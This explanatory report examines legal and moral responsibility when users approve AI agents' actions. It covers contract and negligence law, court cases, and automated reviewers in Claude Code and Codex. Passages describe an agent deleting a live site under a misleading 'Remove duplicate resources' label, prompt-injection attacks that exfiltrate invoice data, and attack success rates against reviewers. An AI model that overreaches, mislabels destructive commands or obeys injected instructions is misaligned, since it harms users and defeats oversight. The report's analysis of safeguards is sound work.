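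Onlookers seem to assign blame more by what each party did wrong than by whether it is human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham tested cases from driving, medicine and the military, and found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm and blamed humans and machines equally for it. When they blamed one party more, they blamed the other less. Nguyen found a similar pattern among jurors, who answered questions about whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. A party that ranked higher than another on these answers received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random.

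An approval prompt gives the user an apparent duty to check and a means to prevent the harm, and it lets the company say that it handed over the decision. Onlookers are likely to blame the user if they learn only that the user had a choice and clicked "allow". They are more likely to blame the company if they also learn what it did wrong, such as describing a dangerous command as routine. News reports and company statements therefore strongly influence whom onlookers blame, because an approval is easy to find in a log, while a design failure may take months to establish. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues from research on disasters that accidents usually have several contributing causes, and that much current work on AI safety ends up passing responsibility to front-line developers and users.

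One of Nguyen's jurors gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another, who was left out of the statistics for failing comprehension checks, raised the company's share from 40% to 75% because the company had not stopped the AI from deleting data without asking. If the company had added an approval prompt and the user had clicked "allow", the files would still have been lost, but neither juror could have made that complaint, and they might have divided the blame differently.

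## Does approving an agent's action make the user legally liable?

A customer who lost data in the engineer's accident couldn't win a lawsuit just by showing that the engineer clicked "allow". The customer would need a legal rule that makes someone liable for the loss, and these rules differ in how they treat approval. An agent's purchases usually bind its user whether or not she approved them. If an agent hurts people or damages property, the user's approval becomes evidence of what she could have foreseen and prevented. Newer AI laws mostly impose duties on companies.

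### Who has to pay for what an agent buys?

*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, considers who is responsible when a user tells an agent to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and it orders 101 two-packs. Most American courts would start from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted.

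The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an order to a person if it was her act. Its official comments count the acts of her "electronic agent", which they describe as her tool, as her own. If a manufacturer programs a computer to order parts whenever stock runs low, the manufacturer has placed the order. A contract can form this way even if no human looked at the order or its terms, so a buyer whose agent orders dog food can't avoid the bill because nobody asked her to approve the purchase.

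Approval strengthens the shop's case, because clicking "buy" can count as a signature if she meant to accept the order. Without that click, she might argue that the agent broke her instructions. In another of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. If a human assistant had done this, the user might not have to pay, because an assistant who exceeds his authority generally binds his employer only if the employer gave the seller reason to think he had it. This protection probably does not cover software. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

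UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind, but they acknowledged in their comments that courts might read the law differently if programs learned to act autonomously. According to the comments, the intention behind a contract made by a machine comes from "the programming and use of the machine", but Proskauer points out that an AI agent's developer does the programming and the user only uses it. A developer could make its agent favour the developer's partner shops, and a purchase from one of them would reflect the developer's intentions as well as the user's. Proskauer doubts that this alone would free the user from the contract, but the user might seek compensation from the developer.

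### How a confirmation screen removes a defence

UETA does let people undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer wants 10 boxes of dog food but types 100 on a shop's website, and the site places the order at once. Under Arizona's version of the law, *Effect of change or error*, she can cancel if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly once she learns of the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

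The shop can avoid the rule by adding a confirmation screen. UETA's drafters suggest this in their comments and wanted to encourage such safeguards. Once the screen has shown the customer "100 boxes" and she has clicked "confirm", she has had her chance to correct the mistake, and the rule no longer applies. It makes no difference whether she, or most people, read the screen.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists confirmation prompts among the ways companies can make purchases less likely to be voided. A prompt can prevent a mistaken order, but it also protects the sale if the customer misses the mistake. If shoppers are anything like Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, prompts will protect sales more reliably than they prevent mistakes.

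The customer can still invoke the law of mistake. An American court may let one party out of a contract if she made a serious mistake and the other party had reason to know of it. A shop that receives an order for 101 two-packs from a household that usually buys two might well have reason to suspect a mistake. But a person can bear the risk of a mistake if she knew her information was limited and treated it as enough, so someone who approves an order she knows she hasn't read has a weak case for getting out of it.

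UETA's rule on errors works much less well when the mistake comes from the user's own AI agent. The rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". In the dog food case, the individual gave a clear instruction and her own software misread it. The shop's website is another person's electronic agent, but she never dealt with it herself. The website may have shown a confirmation screen, which her agent clicked through without her seeing it.

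| What happened | Can the buyer use UETA's rule for individual errors? |
|---|---|
| She typed 100 instead of 10, and the shop's site didn't ask her to confirm | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
| She typed 100 instead of 10 and confirmed it on the shop's site | No |
| Her own agent misread her request and ordered without asking her | Probably not, because the error wasn't hers |
| Her own agent misread her request, and she approved the order without noticing | Unclear |

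The last case is unclear because her careless approval arguably makes the mistake her own, which would help her. The rule then depends on whether the shop's system gave her a chance to correct the mistake, and the approval prompt came from her agent. A court might decide that a chance to correct the order is enough, whoever provided it, but that isn't in the text.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more generously. It says people may avoid transactions an agent enters into if they had no opportunity to correct an error, "even if the user made the error". Arizona's version, however, applies only if the user made the error. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* omits the words "by the individual", so a user there has a better argument that the rule covers her agent's mistakes. She would still have to show that the mistake happened in dealing with someone else's electronic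 agent.

The rule fits better when a shop supplies the agent. A customer who gives the wrong quantity to the shop's assistant has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, much as if she had typed the wrong number into a form. Two users could therefore make the same request and receive the same 101 two-packs but have different rights, depending on whose agent placed the order.

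Another part of UETA could disadvantage people who turn off approval prompts. If a buyer and a seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. Proskauer suggests that having a human confirm purchases might be such a procedure. If so, a buyer who had agreed to confirm large orders but let her agent skip this step couldn't use the rule to cancel a mistaken order, though the seller still could. Ordinary approval prompts probably don't qualify, because the seller usually hasn't agreed to them and may not know they exist.

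### Accepting a purchase afterwards

A user can also become bound after the event through ratification, which means accepting an act that somebody did on her behalf without authority. Ratification has the same effect as authorising the act beforehand. If the user who set a $100 limit receives the £250 shoes, sees the price and wears them for a month, she has probably ratified the purchase. She doesn't have to say "I accept" if her behaviour makes sense only on the basis that she has accepted. She also can't keep the shoes and reject the price.

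Under the *Restatement*, a person generally isn't bound by a ratification if she didn't know the important facts. If the agent had reported "Shoes ordered!" and she had answered "Great", she could still object when she saw the bill. The protection is weaker if she knew that she lacked the facts and accepted anyway. An ordinary approval prompt requires less knowledge than ratification, since a click can bind her to terms she never read.

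Ratification developed for acts by people, and a court that sees the agent as a tool might find nothing to ratify, because the purchase was the user's from the start. The user would often be bound either way. A buyer who uses the goods also loses the right to cancel under UETA's error rule.

During a long session, a user has many chances to ratify an agent's action by accident. Suppose the agent has already ordered shoes and then asks the user whether to book a delivery slot. If the prompt shows the price and she clicks "yes", the shop could treat that as acceptance of the whole purchase, although she was only answering a question about delivery.

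### What approval adds to a negligence claim

Contract law mostly concerns the user and the shop. People outside any agreement usually have to rely on negligence law. They must show that someone owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

Suppose the manager of a block of flats uses an agent to control the heating. On a freezing weekend, it proposes switching off the boiler to save energy. She approves, the pipes burst, and water ruins the stock of the shop next door. Her approval strengthens the shop owner's case against her because it shows that she could easily have prevented the damage. If the prompt read "Turn off heating until Monday", her approval also shows that she could have foreseen it.

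If the prompt had read "Apply weekend schedule", the owner would find it much harder to show that the harm was foreseeable. He would have to argue that a reasonable manager would have opened the schedule. American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the chance of harm multiplied by its size, a test Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. The engineer would do badly under this test because a preview would have taken only a few minutes.

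Courts consider common practice when deciding what is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried radios at the time. A jury could similarly decide that an approver who clicked through prompts was careless, even if almost nobody reads every prompt, at least where a mistake could flood a building.

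The manager could also be negligent if the agent never asked for her approval. If she let it switch off the boiler in winter without setting a minimum temperature, the owner could sue her over that decision. Turning off approval prompts removes her approval as evidence against her, but the decision to turn them off is also evidence.

The shop's owner might also sue the company that made the agent, which would probably argue that the manager's approval was the real cause. In general, another person's carelessness doesn't free a defendant who should have expected it. AI companies would struggle to claim they didn't expect careless approvals, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about the problem. The approval would be a better defence if the company's prompt stated the danger clearly and appeared only when it mattered.

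In practice, the approver may never pay anything. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the owner would sue the company that manages the flats. The engineer's employer could still dismiss her, but her customers would face a further obstacle if they sued, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave those losses to contract law.

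### Two fatal crashes

No well-known court decision has yet divided responsibility for an agent's action that a user approved. Cases from two fatal car crashes show how courts have treated people who were supposed to supervise a machine.

| | Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Key Largo, Florida, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The human | Rafaela Vasquez, paid by Uber to watch a self-driving test car | George McGee, driving his own Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system |
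| What the human did | Looked away from the road, with a TV show streaming on her phone | Bent down to find a dropped phone, with his foot on the accelerator |
| What the machine did | Detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't classify her correctly | Drove past a stop sign and into a parked car |
| Who died | Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road | Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the parked car |
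| What happened in court | Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment | A jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla |

In the Tempe case, an Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

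The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't decide liability, also named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had contributed through poor safety procedures, weak supervision of its drivers and too little effort to counter their complacency. Uber's software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

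This looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone, though Vasquez could see the road and could have braked, which gave her more control than the people in some of Elish's examples. Uber, which had designed the arrangement, settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

The Key Largo jury did divide responsibility this way. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold what it could do. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame, since pressing the accelerator overrode the car's speed control. McGee admitted fault but said he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025, the jury set compensation at about $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of it (roughly $43 million), and added $200 million in punitive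 damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

McGee, who bore two thirds of the fault, therefore did not face the largest bill. He had settled separately before the trial, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault even though he was no longer a defendant. The verdict shows that when a company relies on human approval, a user's carelessness can reduce the company's liability without ending it.

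The two outcomes came from different kinds of law, one criminal and one civil, so they don't show that courts blame employees and spare drivers. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty and can't assign Uber a third of the fault, whereas a civil jury can divide responsibility among everyone involved. An approver whose carelessness causes a serious injury could face both kinds of case, though criminal negligence requires a much greater departure from ordinary care.

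Both drivers were supposed to notice danger while the car kept moving, rather than answer an approval prompt. An AI agent that waits for an answer gives the approver as long as she likes, which makes it easier to call a mistake careless. But Vasquez and McGee could have seen what was ahead by looking up, whereas the prompt showed the engineer nothing about the live site.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

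A dispute over online shopping has produced the most direct ruling so far on who an AI agent's actions should be attributed to. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and sued in November 2025.

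Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win, and temporarily barred Perplexity from using its agent in customers' password-protected accounts. She reasoned that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An earlier ruling had held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users want to let it in, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney extended this to AI agents.

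The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) said that a court must ask whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all before it asks Chesney's question, whether Perplexity had authorisation.

The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers itself. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because everything passed through the browser on the user's machine. In the judges' view, the user accessed Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". They reached the same conclusion under a similar California law.

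Smith adds that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts read its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking it, users who sent the Assistant to Amazon might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had wanted to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for this.

FindLaw reported that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. In September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

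The ruling is narrow. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and sent the case back to the lower court. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) gives interference with another company's computers or business relationships as examples.

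The result might also be different for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts websites from there, as some do, because the judges said that a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. That may be sensible legal advice, but it makes responsibility depend on where the agent connects from, which few users know. A user who gives the same instruction to an agent on her laptop and to one in a data centre has made the same decision both times.

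Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the company should share whatever right of access she has. If the company was using the session for its own purposes, it should itself answer for the access. An approval prompt could be useful evidence here. A user who approved "Add the blue kettle to your basket" has confirmed that this was her task, but her click doesn't show whether the company was also collecting prices for itself.

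In the ruling, the judges treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon because she directed the Assistant and her browser made the connection. They didn't ask whether she had approved each step.

The ruling protects Perplexity by making the user the legally important actor, but doesn't decide whether she was authorised to bring an agent. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. The judges say in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

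Prosecution seems unlikely, since the judges seemed to dislike the idea. Wu also points to *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a police officer who was entitled to use a database did not break the hacking law by searching it for a forbidden purpose. A shopper with a valid Amazon account who uses forbidden software is in a somewhat similar position. She is more likely to lose her account. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of users who break its rules on AI agents, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

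### What AI companies' terms say

If an agent's purchase goes wrong and the user wants her money back from the agent's maker, a court will first look at the terms she accepted at signup. Proskauer found that companies offering early agent products used their terms to deny responsibility for what the products did. The companies also required users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's costs if somebody else sued over the user's use of the product.

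The December 2024 version of OpenAI's general terms for individual users required them to check the service's output before relying on it, "including using human review as appropriate". The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month whose agent wasted $5,000 could therefore expect to recover at most $240, even if the agent was clearly at fault.

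Under terms like these, the approval click may matter less than it seems, because the user has already accepted the duty to review and most of the financial risk, whether or not a prompt ever appears. The prompt adds a record that the company gave her a chance to review.

Such terms don't bind third parties, so they can't stop the owner of a flooded shop from suing the company. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, and consumer law may override them. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that disclaimers that put all the responsibility on users may fail for this reason. Proskauer thinks competition could eventually produce terms that favor customers more, since several AI companies began promising in 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over their models' output.

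### Laws that require or discourage human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to make effective oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

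Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

An approval wouldn't protect a company under either article. An employer that asked an untrained assistant to approve 400 rejections of job applicants an hour would break Article 26 even if she approved every one. The Act doesn't make her personally liable, because its duties fall on the organisations. Other laws determine whether a rejected applicant could sue her or, more likely, her employer. Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems, so neither article would help the engineer.

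The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes injury, harm to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

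Under the directive, the effect of an approval depends on who was harmed. Suppose a defective agent deletes a couple's family photos after the wife clicks "allow". If the photos were hers, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation because her carelessness contributed to the loss. If they were her husband's, her approval wouldn't reduce what the company owed him, although national law might let the company recover part of the money from her. The engineer's employer couldn't use the directive to claim for its database, since only individuals can claim and the data was professional.

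Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, so a company can blame a person who carelessly approved the agent's action.

California's AB 316 applies to users as well as developers. The manager who approved switching off the boiler couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had made the decision alone. She could argue that the prompt hid the danger, because that argument concerns what she could foresee and what the company did wrong. Ordinary negligence law still determines how much her approval counts, so AB 316 itself neither shields the company nor increases her liability for approving the action.

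The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". The engineer intended to run `terraform destroy` but not to delete the live site. Her approval could protect the developer if "unintended" referred to the command, but if it referred to the deletion, the developer might have to compensate the customers even though she had clicked "allow".

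## Which alternatives to approving every action work better, and who answers for them?

A company that doubts its staff read approval prompts can hand the decisions to an automated reviewer, have people set rules in advance, put better information into the prompts, or add a second approver. It can also limit what the agent can damage. These options differ in how much harm they prevent and in whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for the harm they don't.

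### Automated review in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an automated reviewer in March as a research preview. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and current versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. In October, Anthropic made it the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Narrow standing rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The reviewer checks the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside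 services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

It does this in two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone would stop 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cuts this to 0.4%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes tool output because web pages and files may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of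 them.

In the database example, the reviewer would have received the engineer's request, the command that unpacked the archive, and `terraform destroy`, but not the misleading description "Remove duplicate resources". It also wouldn't have received the contents of the state file, so it couldn't have known that the file listed the live site. To save the database, it would have had to decide that the request to remove "the duplicates" didn't clearly cover a command that destroys everything Terraform manages.

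The reviewer might well have got this wrong. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions its reviewer had missed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

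When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running unattended, it stops. If the reviewing server fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

This design stops far more harm than prompts do, if Anthropic's comparison with paid testers is even roughly right. It also holds up fairly well against people trying to defeat it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the reviewer, it missed 7%.

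### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it starts with a sandbox, a computer-enforced limit on which files and networks the agent can reach. The agent works inside the sandbox without asking, and a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only three ended with the agent stopping to ask a person.

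| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the permissions already set |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools |
| After repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session: the person approves actions again | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50: the agent's current turn ends |
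| How it starts | By default | The user turns it on |

The last row describes the command-line version of Codex in August 2026, when a new release let users turn on Auto-review with a single option. Before that, users had to set three options correctly, and a mistake in any of them brought back the prompts for human approval (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, adds that the reviewer can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the database example, it could have opened the state file and found the live site there. But it also reads whatever the agent and any attacker have written, which makes it easier to mislead. OpenAI's testers found ways to trick it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. The reviewer also never examines anything the agent does inside the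 sandbox.

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is therefore better evidence about the two companies' agents than about their reviewers, since auto mode's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

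### Who answers when the reviewer misses something?

An automated reviewer can't owe anyone an explanation or pay compensation. If it had let the engineer's command through, any explanation or compensation would have had to come from the engineer, her employer or Anthropic.

The engineer's responsibility depends partly on whether she chose to rely on the reviewer. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes choosing to switch to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting that any failure "was on me". Vonk thinks a default is different because it also applies to people who never thought about it. They do get a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, but one notice is weak evidence that they accepted the risk.

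She also chose to give the agent access to the live site, which the default didn't decide for her, and she could have gone back to manual approval for this task. Some experienced users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, as saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." When he works with Terraform on live systems, he leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand.

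That standard is reasonable for a cloud engineer but harsh on a shop owner who installed the agent last week and doesn't know which of her requests are dangerous.

Anthropic's advice makes sense only if the person switches over for one short task and reads every command, as Kunsman describes. A standing rule that requires a prompt for `terraform destroy` is a more dependable way to get the same result. Such rules still work in auto mode, so the engineer would see one prompt that afternoon instead of fifty.

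There is a stronger case for holding the employer responsible, because it can change the arrangement for everyone. Administrators can turn auto mode off, set a different starting mode, or add actions the reviewer must never allow. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If one of them loses customer data in a mode her employer chose, it would be odd to ask first why she hadn't switched it off. In Codex, the employer's review policy overrides the employee's own.

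Anthropic decided how cautious the reviewer should be. The complete system missed 17% of Anthropic's real cases of overreach, while the quick first stage alone missed 6.6%, so adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 50 harmful ones, the same rate as in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts. The first stage alone would wrongly block 850 harmless actions and miss about three harmful ones. Both stages together would wrongly block 40 and miss eight or nine.

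That may be the right choice, because people who are interrupted 850 times tend to turn the protection off. But Anthropic made the choice for all users, knowing roughly what the results would be, and it had time and data that no approver has. So it seems fair to expect Anthropic to explain the misses, even when no single miss shows that it was careless. It might not pay for them, though, given the terms that users of such products usually accept.

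Automated review therefore makes it less obvious who is responsible than a log with a name beside each command, but it probably divides responsibility more fairly. The engineer can explain why she used this mode on a live site, her employer why one person could delete that site, and Anthropic why the reviewer allowed the deletion. The danger is that onlookers will ask only the engineer to explain, because she had a manual mode she didn't use, like the car owners in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues.

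One arrangement in Codex makes the user's responsibility quite clear. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can select it from a list and approve a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. The user has gone out of her way to overrule a specific objection, which is very different from clicking "allow" on the latest of many similar prompts.

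### Rules that people set in advance

Standing rules could protect users better than approving every action and make it clearer who is responsible, because a person sets them calmly before the agent starts and her decision is recorded. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away.

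One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
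|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action. They also blocked less than people with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

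The rules themselves caused little of the harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted about most of the unrequested actions, and they approved 67% of those. People who were asked about every action allowed only 40% of the same seven actions. If the people with rules had been equally strict when prompted, they would have blocked about 61% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group without rules.

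Yan's experiment can't show why the people who set rules were more lenient. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the important limits were already in place, so any action that still reached them seemed acceptable. They reported as much control as the other groups.

Caution about unknown cases explains some of the "ask" rules, since a ban on spending money would also have stopped the ride to the airport. It explains less about the rules for private information. Both actions involving private information went beyond the task, so "never" would not have blocked anything the task needed, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know in advance which actions would come up, though, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

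The group with the automated reviewer only partly resembled users of auto mode, because its reviewer could allow an action or pass it to the participant but couldn't block it. The reviewer passed on all seven of the unrequested actions, and participants then approved them 46% of the time. Blocking everything it passed on would have prevented all seven, but also three actions the user needed. Seven scripted actions are thin evidence about any reviewer's accuracy, but here too the unrequested actions went through because people approved them.

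An "allow" or "never" rule makes it clear who is responsible, because the person chose it for a whole class of actions and can explain why. An "ask" rule doesn't, because she still has to approve each action like an ordinary approver. The log can even misrepresent what she wanted, since it would show her approval but not any earlier objection. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various examples. The assistant later asked 56 times about an unrequested action that the person had said it should never take, and people approved 24 of those actions.

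The study was a simulation with nothing at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules alone, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among the participants recruited earlier. The results are mostly a warning about broad rules with a comfortable middle option. They don't count against narrow bans, such as those engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use to stop their agents from deleting whole folders.

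### Prompts that show what an action completes

Some harmful actions look harmless when viewed one at a time. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver has no reason to refuse unless she knows where the file's contents came from.

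The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a screen designed for this problem. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states in a sentence or two what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. In the example, the screen would show that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The person decides whether this breaks the rule. A separate program tracks where each file's contents came from, so the statement never relies on the agent's account.

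Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
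| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Harmful approvals fell by 31 points from the plainest screen to the ledger, and about 22 of those points came from showing people more facts. The rest may have come from better organisation, since the ledger contained nothing that wasn't already in the log. After adjustment, the estimated gain from organisation was 7.9 points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction in harmful approvals of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. The ledger and the log did equally badly on harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, with 7 of 30 approved on each.

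Such a screen might have saved the engineer's live database by telling her that the command would delete it along with everything else listed in the archived file.

Answering 50 prompts on the detailed screen, at 33 seconds each, would take almost half an hour, compared with about 14 minutes for the plain version. People at work see very few harmful requests, so they may start skipping the statement just as they skip the description now. A detailed screen is better suited to a few serious actions than to every command.

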